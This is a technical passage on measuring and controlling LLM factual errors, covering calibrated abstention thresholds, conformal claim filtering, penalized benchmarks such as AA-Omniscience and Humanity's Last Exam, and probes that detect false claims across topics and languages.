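A threshold whose observed error rate is within the limit may have met it by chance. Suppose the limit is 5% and a threshold accepts 50 calibration answers, but its true error rate is 10%. There is an 11% chance that two or fewer of those answers are wrong, in which case the threshold would pass. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. The observed error rate can also rise above the limit and fall back below it as the threshold loosens. In the earlier table of ten answers, the first seven meet a 30% limit, but the first six and the first eight do not.

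Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, give an exact example in which a published rule for choosing a threshold exceeds its promised error limit. The rule picks the loosest threshold that looks safe on the calibration data. Their alternative first uses separate data to certify a stricter threshold, then allows only a limited number of steps beyond it.

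A more common remedy is to require that an upper confidence bound on the error rate, rather than the observed rate, stays within the limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson bound for this. At 95% confidence, this bound is the highest error rate that would produce as few errors as were observed, or fewer, at least 5% of the time.

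The calculation is simplest when none of the accepted answers is wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance that n independent answers would all be right is 0.99ⁿ. To support a 1% limit at 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.99) = 298.07

The operator therefore needs 299 accepted answers with no errors. The table gives the number needed for other limits and for cases where one or two answers are wrong.

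| Limit | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The 299 answers must be ones the system accepted, so a system that answers 40% of questions needs about 750 labelled questions. Even then, a system that meets the limit may fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the chance of 299 answers without an error is 22%. The calculation also assumes that the operator fixed the threshold beforehand. If the operator instead tries 20 thresholds on the same data, Dong and Shinnou's proof divides the permitted 5% chance of failure among them. Each threshold then gets 0.25%, which raises the requirement from 299 accepted answers to 597. The 150 calibration questions in the study by Phillips and colleagues are too few to support a 1% limit at the 95% level, whatever confidence score is used.

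Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models, using semantic entropy from ten samples as the score. They randomly split each dataset into calibration and test halves 100 times. The table shows results for four models on TriviaQA, averaged over the splits that produced a threshold.

| Model | Errors without abstention | Splits with a threshold, 5% limit | Errors among accepted, 5% limit | Answered, 5% limit | Answered, 10% limit |
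|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 16.3% | 66 | 3.8% | 24% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.5% | 96 | 3.7% | 39% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 100 | 4.2% | 72% | 94% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 1 | 5.7% | 30% | 57% |

With a 10% error limit, most models still answer a useful share of questions, but halving the limit can eliminate most of the answers. Vicuna's only success at 5% was on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set, where the larger 13-billion-parameter model found a threshold in 14 of 100 splits. The average error rate in those 14 was 5.5%, above the limit. The guarantee limits how often the procedure returns a bad threshold across all calibration sets, including those that yield no threshold. If the procedure rarely returns a threshold, most of the few it does return may have passed by chance.

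The experiments also depart from the proof by trying every calibration score as a threshold without dividing the allowed chance of failure among them. Dong and Shinnou justify this with a procedure that tests thresholds in a fixed order and must stop at the first failure, but their published algorithm continues past failures and keeps the last threshold that passes. The low error rates are encouraging, but the proof does not cover the thresholds that produced them. On TriviaQA, an answer also counts as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference answer is at least 0.6, and this type of label can be unreliable.

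### Deleting claims until the text is correct

For longer texts, an operator may prefer to delete doubtful claims instead of withholding the whole answer. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that use labelled examples to set thresholds with a guaranteed average success rate, can also provide an error limit here. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced this approach in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. Their filter splits an answer into claims, deletes those with the lowest confidence scores and merges the rest. With a 10% limit, at least 90% of filtered answers should contain no incorrect claims, which is much stricter than 90% of claims being correct.

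The first step is to find, for each labelled calibration answer, the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. In the earlier example about Marie Curie, the false place of death had an uncertainty of 0.25, or a confidence of 0.75. If the filter keeps only claims above the threshold, the lowest safe threshold is 0.75. At that threshold, the filter keeps her birthplace, the Nobel Prize and the year of death, but deletes her correct year of birth, which had a confidence of only 0.71. An answer with no false claims needs no deletions, so its threshold is zero.

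The next step is to sort these thresholds and take one near the top:

position = (number of calibration answers + 1) × (1 − limit), rounded up

With 99 answers and a 10% limit, the formula gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the filter uses the 90th smallest threshold. The lowest safe threshold for a new answer of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions relative to the 99 known ones: below the smallest, between any two neighbours, or above the largest. In 90 of those positions, it is no higher than the 90th smallest, so the filter removes every false claim from the new answer. With a limit below 1%, the formula would require a 100th threshold, which doesn't exist, so the filter would have to delete everything.

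Only the most confident false claim in each calibration answer affects the threshold, so when many answers have a false claim ranked near the top, the filter has to delete a lot of true text, even if the score ranks most claims well.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims themselves, with the help of Google. Their best practical score came from generating five more answers and counting how many contained the claim. For biographies, the share of answers with no false claim rose from about 25% to 80% when the filter removed about half the claims. For questions people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points when the filter removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, a similar gain required removing only about a tenth of the claims.

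In one biography from these tests, the filter removed a journalist's date and place of birth and his award nominations but kept his career and his books. In another case, GPT-4 listed four people named John Estes, and the filter kept only the blues musician.

### What the average covers

The conformal guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new questions. The filter calibrated on 99 answers has an expected success rate of 90%, but the rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 points. For roughly one calibration set in twenty, more than 15% of filtered texts would contain a false claim. Mohri and Hashimoto used only 25 answers for calibration, and their measured rates varied by about 9 points. Because the guarantee is an average, conformal filtering can work with fewer examples than a confidence bound. For a 1% limit, it needs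 99 answers instead of 299, but it does not give 95% confidence that the chosen threshold meets the limit.

The guarantee is also only as accurate as the labels used for calibration, and it requires new questions and answers to resemble the calibration ones. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated a filter on Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 claims and applied it to text from a small Qwen model. The share of fully correct texts could fall below the target, especially for mathematics and when the target was strict.

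In another experiment, they replaced some of the true claims in test answers with plausible false ones written by another model. The share of correct outputs fell sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers restored that share, but it also made the thresholds stricter, which left many more outputs empty.

An empty text contains no false claims, so it counts as correct. Suppose a filter processes 100 answers and leaves 60 empty, 30 with only true claims and 10 with at least one false claim. It meets a 90% target exactly, yet a quarter of the non-empty texts contain a false claim. Chen and colleagues therefore propose reporting the non-empty rate, 40% in this example, and the share of non-empty texts that are fully correct, 75% here. The second figure matters more for an operator who promises readers reliable text.

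### Different thresholds for different prompts

The average can also hide differences between subjects. If half the questions concern inventions and half concern landmarks, a filter can meet a 90% target when 97% of the texts about inventions are correct but only 83% of those about landmarks are. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) sets a separate guarantee for each predefined group of questions, though it notes that a filter can meet such a guarantee and still keep too few claims to be useful.

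*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the threshold to each prompt without using a label for its subject. Its filter uses uncertainty instead of confidence, so it keeps claims below a cutoff. A small neural network predicts a suitable cutoff from a numerical representation of the prompt. On a separate set of labelled answers, the method divides each answer's true safe cutoff by the predicted one, then picks a ratio that is safe for the target share of answers. If that ratio is 0.9 and the network predicts 0.02 for a prompt about a landmark and 0.05 for one about an invention, the filter uses cutoffs of 0.018 and 0.045.

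The argument about positions also applies to these ratios, because the network was trained on other answers. The average guarantee therefore holds even if the network's predictions are poor. Poor predictions only make it less likely that each subject will be close to the target.

The researchers generated 300 texts on each of eight topics with each model and had GPT-4o label the claims. They measured uncertainty with claim-conditioned probability, which had the best PR-AUC of the six scores they compared. They aimed for 80% of filtered texts to be fully correct. Each cell below shows the share of filtered texts that were fully correct, followed by the share of claims the filter kept, averaged over 100 random splits.

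| Topic | Mistral 7B, one threshold | Mistral 7B, adaptive | Gemma 3 12B, one threshold | Gemma 3 12B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 86%, 13% | 81%, 17% | 86%, 12% | 80%, 17% |
| Biographies | 81%, 18% | 80%, 19% | 75%, 20% | 80%, 17% |
| Artworks | 75%, 10% | 81%, 8% | 65%, 19% | 81%, 11% |
| Books | 84%, 15% | 81%, 16% | 86%, 16% | 81%, 20% |
| Cities | 79%, 18% | 80%, 17% | 86%, 13% | 81%, 16% |
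| Movies | 84%, 16% | 79%, 19% | 88%, 15% | 80%, 19% |
| Landmarks | 73%, 18% | 79%, 15% | 80%, 19% | 79%, 21% |
| Events | 78%, 19% | 82%, 16% | 74%, 21% | 78%, 19% |

With one threshold for all topics, only 65% of Gemma's texts about artworks were fully correct. The adaptive method raised this to 81%. Across the eight topics, the average distance from the target fell from 3.6 to 0.9 points for Mistral and from 6.5 to 0.9 for Gemma. At a stricter 95% target, Mistral's average distance fell from 1.9 to 0.6 points.

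These distances are averages over 100 splits, and individual splits varied more. The adaptive method's results for a topic typically had a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points, compared with 3 to 4 for the single threshold. About 4 points can come from chance, since each split had only about 90 test texts per topic, and the rest probably comes from training the network. An operator who calibrates once therefore cannot count on every topic being within a point of the target.

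Both methods delete a large share of the text. The adaptive filter mainly moves deletions from one topic to another. It kept an average of 3.7 claims per text for Mistral and 4.8 for Gemma, and removed about four in five of the correct claims. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter kept about half the claims at the same target, but it used GPT-4 and a different score. Rubashevskii and colleagues' texts were also long, with more than 20 claims each for Mistral, and each extra claim is another chance for a confident error.

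The topic results rely on GPT-4o's labels, which the researchers compared with human judgements on only 40 claims, about five per topic. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.90, and in most of its disagreements with people, it rejected a correct claim. Such mistakes make the filter stricter than necessary. Five claims per topic are too few to show whether the labels are equally accurate for artworks and cities, so labelling errors could explain some of the differences between topics.

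If the operator knows each question's topic, calibrating separately for each topic is simpler and came closer to the target, within an average of 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.5 for Gemma. This requires enough labelled texts on every topic. To support a 1% limit at 95% confidence for each of eight topics separately, the operator would need at least 299 accepted texts per topic, or 2,392 in all, with no errors.

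## Public tests that let a model decline to answer

The methods for guaranteeing an error limit need a confidence score for every answer, but many public tests record only whether a model answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined. These counts give one coverage and one selective risk, which is a single point on the risk-coverage curve. Scores A and B, which ordered the ten example answers differently, both have one error among their top five. If a model gave only the top five answers under either score, it would answer half the questions and get 20% of those wrong. Its test results would be the same with both scores, although their AURCs are 0.251 and 0.358.

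### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that ordinary grading encourages guessing. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for declining. A version of the argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

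Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the prompt. The prompt names a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile if this expected score is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t turns the condition into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and adding pt to both sides leaves p > t. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 therefore require penalties of 1, 3 and 9, respectively. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.

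The table applies four thresholds to the ten example answers.

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 | −6 | −30 |
| Top five | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | −5 |
| Top four | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −6 |
| Top two | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With t = 0.75, answering every question scores 6 − 4 × 3 = −6. Four answers have a confidence above 0.75, and submitting only those four scores 3 − 3 = 0. Submitting only the two most confident answers scores 2, the best result for this ordering, but nobody could have known in advance to stop at two. If the confidences were calibrated, the top four would also score 2 on average, so the actual score of 0 reflects either overconfidence or bad luck.

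The score also follows directly from the point on the risk-coverage curve:

score per question = coverage × (1 − selective risk / (1 − t))

It is positive only if selective risk is below 1 − t, which is 25% when t is 0.75. The top four answers include one error, so their selective risk is exactly at that limit.

Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the threshold because how cautious a model should be depends on the penalty for errors. They argue that when the penalty is hidden, no single model will be best in general unless it is always right. Stating the threshold means the same model can be best at every threshold, by declining whenever its chance of being right is below it. Testers can check for this behaviour by repeating the test at several thresholds and comparing accuracy and error rates, which also gives several points on the curve instead of one.

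### AA-Omniscience

The best-known public test that penalizes wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The original set (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, revised or removed ambiguous ones, and filtered for difficulty by testing leading models. Because of the difficulty filter, error rates are probably much higher than on everyday questions.

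Models have no search tools or other context. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than giving a wrong answer, which leaves each model to decide how confident is confident enough. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original version, grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. The index is then:

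index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong. This standard is looser than the 5% or 1% error limits that an operator might promise. Partially correct answers score 0, so a vague but accurate answer scores the same as declining.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model declining every question would have scored 0 and come fourth, but they say this was not a problem in practice because every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

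Scores have risen a lot since then. As of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score (formerly called the index) of 67 at its Max setting. Version 1.1, launched in October, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so comparing 67 with the earlier 4.8 if anything understates the progress. Fable answered 79% of the questions correctly. Since the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, it got about 12% wrong, and the remaining 9% were partially correct or not attempted. Some of the questions are public, but models show little sign of having memorized them. Across 86 models, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on public questions than on private ones.

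### What the hallucination rate leaves out

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out correct answers. The rate is therefore neither the share of all questions answered wrongly nor the share of given answers that are wrong. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Two models can have the same rate and very different numbers of errors, as in this invented example with no partially correct answers:

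| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 20% |
| Incorrect | 10% | 40% |
| Not attempted | 10% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 50% |
| Selective risk | 11% | 67% |
| Net score | 70 | −20 |

A model's overall error rate is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions it did not get right. If GPT-5.5's reported hallucination rate of 86% and accuracy of 57% are correct, its overall error rate is 0.86 × 43%, or 37%, which is about 0.65 wrong answers for every right one. The website Live in the Future instead divided 86% by 57% and concluded that the model gives about 1.5 wrong answers for every right one.

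A model with a lower hallucination rate can give less reliable answers. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, so it got about 22% of all questions wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus had a hallucination rate of about 49% and an accuracy of 36%, so it got about 31% wrong. Leaving aside partially correct answers, about 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with 46% of Opus's.

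The December 2026 standings also have different leaders on the two measures. Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. Fable has the best net score, but its published figures imply a hallucination rate between 51% and 63%. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis' page listed another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. Small models know relatively few obscure facts, so they probably achieve such rates by declining most questions.

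### What a penalty rewards

The argument for penalizing wrong answers is that scoring on accuracy alone rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues compare two hypothetical models with the same knowledge, one that indicates when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The one that guesses scores higher on every benchmark that counts only right answers. They doubt that a few specialized hallucination tests can offset this, so they want penalties in the mainstream benchmarks that developers try hardest to improve on. Artificial Analysis has taken a step in this direction. Raschka reports in *AA Intelligence Index* that accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the company's general ranking of models, and avoiding hallucinations for another 5%.

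Any penalty reflects just one judgment of how bad a wrong answer is, and a different penalty can change the ranking. With a penalty of 9 instead of 1, Fable's answers would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29. Gemini 4 Carbon gets at most about 4% of questions wrong, so it would overtake Fable as long as it answers at least 15% correctly. A medical service might prefer that ranking, while someone looking for ideas to check might prefer the original. The recalculation is unfair to Fable in one respect, because Fable might have declined more often if the prompt had mentioned a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues accept that the right penalty depends on the application and the users, and that any threshold in a general benchmark will be somewhat arbitrary, which is partly why they want the prompt to state it.

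A more serious objection is that a model can score better by declining more often, without getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 right and 700 wrong, for a net score of −40 and a hallucination rate of 100%. If it instead declines 900 of them at random, it gets 30 right and 70 wrong on average. Its net score rises to −4 and its hallucination rate falls to 70/970, or about 7%, even though 70% of the answers it gives are still wrong.

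Random declining cannot produce a high positive score, so Fable's 67 is good evidence that it can answer many of the questions correctly. The score is much weaker evidence about how reliably Fable declines the questions it would get wrong, because a model that answered every question and got 84% right would have a net score of 68. To separate the two abilities, testers could also require an answer to every question. If the model is much less accurate on the questions it had declined than on those it had answered, its choices about when to decline track its errors to some extent.

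OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, states that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. This is true, but how many useful answers a model has to withhold depends on how well its uncertainty tracks its errors. A single penalized score does not measure this.

### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, asks each model to state its confidence instead of letting it decline. Scale Labs, which publishes a leaderboard, ranks models by accuracy but also uses the stated confidences to compute a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. Like ECE, this measure compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin, but it squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root:

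RMS calibration error = √(sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × gap²)

For the ten example answers in two bins, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.10. The RMS error is 0.079, slightly above the ECE of 0.075, because squaring gives more weight to the larger gap.

The table shows some of Scale AI's figures from 1 May 2026, as reproduced in Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam*. They predate the newest models. The last column is the sum of the first two. A model that stated this confidence for every question would have the published error.

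| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Constant confidence with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67% | 91% |
| Nova Pro | 4% | 80% | 84% |

These errors are very large, but they depend heavily on accuracy. GPT-5.4 Pro's calibration error is less than half of Nova Pro's, yet each model would get its error by stating just over 80% confidence on every question. So a model's calibration error can fall as it learns more of the answers, even if it keeps stating the same confidence. Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro have similar accuracy, so the difference between their errors, 51% and 38%, is better evidence that they state confidence differently.

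GPT-5.4 Pro could bring its calibration error close to zero by stating 44% confidence for every question, but that wouldn't help anyone find the wrong answers. The individual confidences are more informative than the published figure because testers could use them to plot the whole risk-coverage curve or compute AUROC. Researchers have also found ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers in the set, which can affect the results.

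### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asks leading chatbots the same questions every day. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), covers ten weeks of testing. People graded repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The criteria include whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and whether its answers stay materially the same over time and across different wordings of a question.

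Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation about the more sensitive topics. The report's subtitle nevertheless refers to a "confidence problem". Chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases, answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. The test's 22 questions are too few to give a precise error rate, and the results include no confidence score to compare with correctness.

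Day-to-day changes in a chatbot's answers also differ from the disagreement that sampling methods measure. When a system draws ten answers at once, the model and its information stay the same, but over several days a chatbot may find new web pages or its developer may update it. In an earlier trial, Full Fact identified 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots gave corrected answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, which suggests that new information had changed their answers. Others kept giving incorrect information.

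## Claim detectors tested on new topics, languages and answer formats

Trained claim detectors such as SpanUQ learn from labelled claims, but people ask models about far more subjects than the labels cover. An operator therefore needs to know whether a detector trained on biographies can find errors in an answer about a film, and whether one trained on quiz answers works on longer text.

### An uncertainty head for biographies

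In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained a probe they call an uncertainty head. It has about 10 million parameters, runs alongside a language model without changing the model's output, and adds about 5% to generation time.

For each token, the uncertainty head receives attention weights and the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at that position. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model processes the current one. Every layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights, and the uncertainty head takes the weights on the previous two tokens from all of them. In the false claim that Marie Curie died in Paris, the inputs for "Paris" would include every attention head's weights on "died" and "in", along with the log-probabilities of "Paris" and its most likely alternatives.

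A small network compresses these inputs and marks which tokens belong to the claim. A one- or two-layer transformer, the same type of network as the language model but much smaller, then combines information from across the text. The head averages the results over the claim's tokens, and a classifier turns the average into a score for how likely the claim is to be false.

Shelmanov and colleagues found that most attention heads' weights had almost no correlation with errors. A few heads' weights had a moderate correlation, which was strongest for the weight on the previous token. The researchers did not establish why, so only experiments can show where the pattern holds.

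Mistral 7B wrote 3,300 biographies for the training data. GPT-4o split them into about 58,000 claims and labelled each one, much as GPT-4 did for LM-Polygraph. Labelling cost about $100. The test labels came from the same procedure.

### Seven new topics

The tests used 100 prompts about famous people and 100 on each of seven other topics. The table gives the PR-AUC for finding unsupported claims, next to the chance level. No untrained score did better than claim-conditioned probability on any topic.

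| Topic | Chance | Claim-conditioned probability | Best other trained detector | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Films | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
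| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The drop from 0.66 on biographies to 0.47 on films is probably due largely to false claims being about a third as common in the texts about films. If the false-alarm rate is always some power of recall, as in the earlier example that used the cube, the head's results correspond to an AUROC of about 0.76 on biographies, 0.77 on films and 0.70 on landmarks, with the other topics in between. These are rough estimates because real curves have other shapes, but they suggest that the head lost little of its ability to rank claims on most new topics.

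A PR-AUC of 0.34 on landmarks is better than the 0.20 of claim-conditioned probability, but it still means that about two in three claims flagged for readers to check would be true on average.

### How new the topics are

The new topics resemble the training data in almost everything except the subject. All the prompts ask the same model for a general description of something famous. Four of the seven also ask about people: a film's cast, a book's author, an artwork's artist and an invention's inventor. Many of the resulting claims could appear unchanged in a biography.

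GPT-4o also labelled both the training and test claims, so part of the head's score could come from learning GPT-4o's labelling errors, as with SpanUQ's automatic labels. The results therefore support using the head on encyclopedia-style answers from the same model without new labels, but they are little evidence of how it would perform on legal advice or document summaries. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tests probes under larger shifts, in five settings of increasing difficulty.

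Training on more topics raised PR-AUC very little. Shelmanov and colleagues trained another head on the biographies plus every other topic except the one being tested. PR-AUC rose by 0.01 on films and artworks, by 0.02 on events, and not at all on the other four. The average gain was below 0.01, which is too small to distinguish from chance without error bars, though they take it as a sign that more diverse training data could help further. They do not report a head trained on the test topic itself, so their experiment can't show how much labels from that topic would help.

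Shelmanov says in *Truth from uncertainty* (2025), an article from his university, MBZUAI, that the head uses attention instead of hidden states because a detector that reads hidden states "tends to memorize which topics it handles well and which it doesn't". On held-out biographies, adding hidden states to the head's inputs lowered PR-AUC from 0.64 to 0.59, and versions with hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the data.

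The topic tests give this explanation less support. SAPLMA, a simpler probe that reads only hidden states, scored 0.12 lower than the uncertainty head on biographies and an average of 0.09 lower on the new topics. If hidden states mainly encoded which topics the model knows, the gap should have been larger on the new topics. Lower chance levels may have narrowed the gap, and the two probes also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

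### From English to three other languages

For the language test, Shelmanov and colleagues trained a head for Gemma 2 9B on English biographies and applied it to 100 biographies in each of three other languages.

| Language | Chance | Best untrained score | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Russian | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| German | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

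The head beats the best untrained score in every language, although a simpler attention-based probe, Lookback Lens, also reaches 0.58 in Russian. Russian has the highest PR-AUC, but a third of the Russian claims were false, which raises PR-AUC. The same rough conversion gives an AUROC of about 0.75 in English, 0.73 in Chinese, 0.72 in German and 0.68 in Russian, so the head probably performs worst in Russian.

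MBZUAI describes the head as 9% to 13% better than "other systems" in these languages. Those figures are absolute differences in PR-AUC of 0.09 to 0.13, measured only against the best untrained score.

These results are better evidence about the effect of language than the LM-Polygraph results because they come from a single model, while LM-Polygraph used a different model for most languages. Shelmanov suggests that errors leave similar patterns inside the model in different languages. However, the subject, the task and the labelling model stayed the same. GPT-4o's labels may also be less accurate outside English, as GPT-4's were in the LM-Polygraph check.

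### Nineteen kinds of input under the same conditions

The uncertainty head differs from the methods it was compared with in both inputs and design, so we can't tell from its results which of the two matters. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of such choices by changing one at a time. They compared 19 sets of inputs drawn from hidden states, token probabilities, attention and combinations of these. They also varied the type of probe, the number of training labels, the prompt and the source of the labels.

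The experiments used five open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and seven question sets. Three sets ask for short factual answers, two ask yes-or-no questions, and two are multiple choice. The default probe is linear, meaning it multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The table gives AUROC for probes tested on the dataset they were trained on, on a different dataset with the same kind of question, and on a different kind of question. The first column averages all five models, while the other two cover only Qwen3 8B, so the first is not exactly comparable with the others.

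| Input to the probe | Same dataset | Same kind of question | Different kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Last hidden state | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Attention to prompt versus answer | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Attention to last two tokens | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Token entropy | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

Internal variance consists of three numbers. Two measure how much the hidden states vary from layer to layer, and the third is token entropy. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on them from about 800 answers can pick up many patterns that predict errors in one dataset but not in another. A probe with three inputs can pick up fewer of these patterns, which probably explains why it does worse on familiar data and much better on a different kind of question.

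Compression alone doesn't make a detector reliable on different kinds of question, though. A density-based input with one number per layer fell to 0.46 on them. Srey and colleagues found that single measures of variation between layers were also unstable, because probes trained on different datasets could rank the same answers in nearly opposite orders. This may be why token entropy falls below 0.5. With Gemma 3 12B, the compressed inputs again tended to lose less than hidden states and attention, but the individual inputs ranked in a substantially different order.

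Attention to the last two tokens, the uncertainty head's main input, transfers worse than hidden states in this experiment. This is evidence against the idea that attention generally transfers better. However, the experiment averages the attention weights over each answer and uses a linear probe, so the head's transformer might still extract something more robust. In Srey and colleagues' transfer tests, more complex probes improved results for some weak inputs but generally lowered performance on new data.

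### Prompts and labels

The prompt affects the signals that a probe reads. Srey and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions in three ways: with the answer alone, with one sentence of reasoning first, and with step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning did not reduce the models' accuracy, but the probes generally did worst with one sentence of reasoning and recovered some of the loss with longer reasoning. In mathematics, however, reasoning improved both Gemma's accuracy and the probes' detection of its errors. Srey and colleagues recommend direct answers by default, but a probe trained on direct answers may need retesting if the operator later asks the model to reason.

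On the three short-answer sets, probes trained on an LLM judge's labels did better than those trained on labels from ROUGE or AlignScore. On 100 answers to science questions, the judge agreed with a person 94% of the time, compared with 60% for AlignScore and 55% for ROUGE-L. The probes trained on the judge's labels probably had a small advantage because the same judge also supplied the test labels, but its much higher agreement with the person suggests that most of the gain is real.

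A judge model that works on short answers can fail on claims. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which judged the short answers, accepted all 104 sampled claims about books, so its agreement with people was no better than chance. Srey and colleagues therefore switched to GPT-5.4-mini for the claims.

### From short answers to claims

For the hardest test, Srey and colleagues trained probes on about 7,000 answers from all seven question sets and applied them to claims in open-ended text. Three models each wrote text on 500 subjects, made up of 100 people from Min and colleagues' dataset and 50 subjects from each of the eight topics that Shelmanov's group used. This test changed the subject, the format, the unit being scored and the labelling model at once, unlike the uncertainty head's topic test.

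For comparison, they trained other probes on 256 labelled claims from the first set of biographies. The table gives the average AUROC on the eight other sets.

| Score | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, untrained | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Internal variance, trained on short answers | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
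| Last hidden state, trained on short answers | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Internal variance, trained on biography claims | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Last hidden state, trained on biography claims | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

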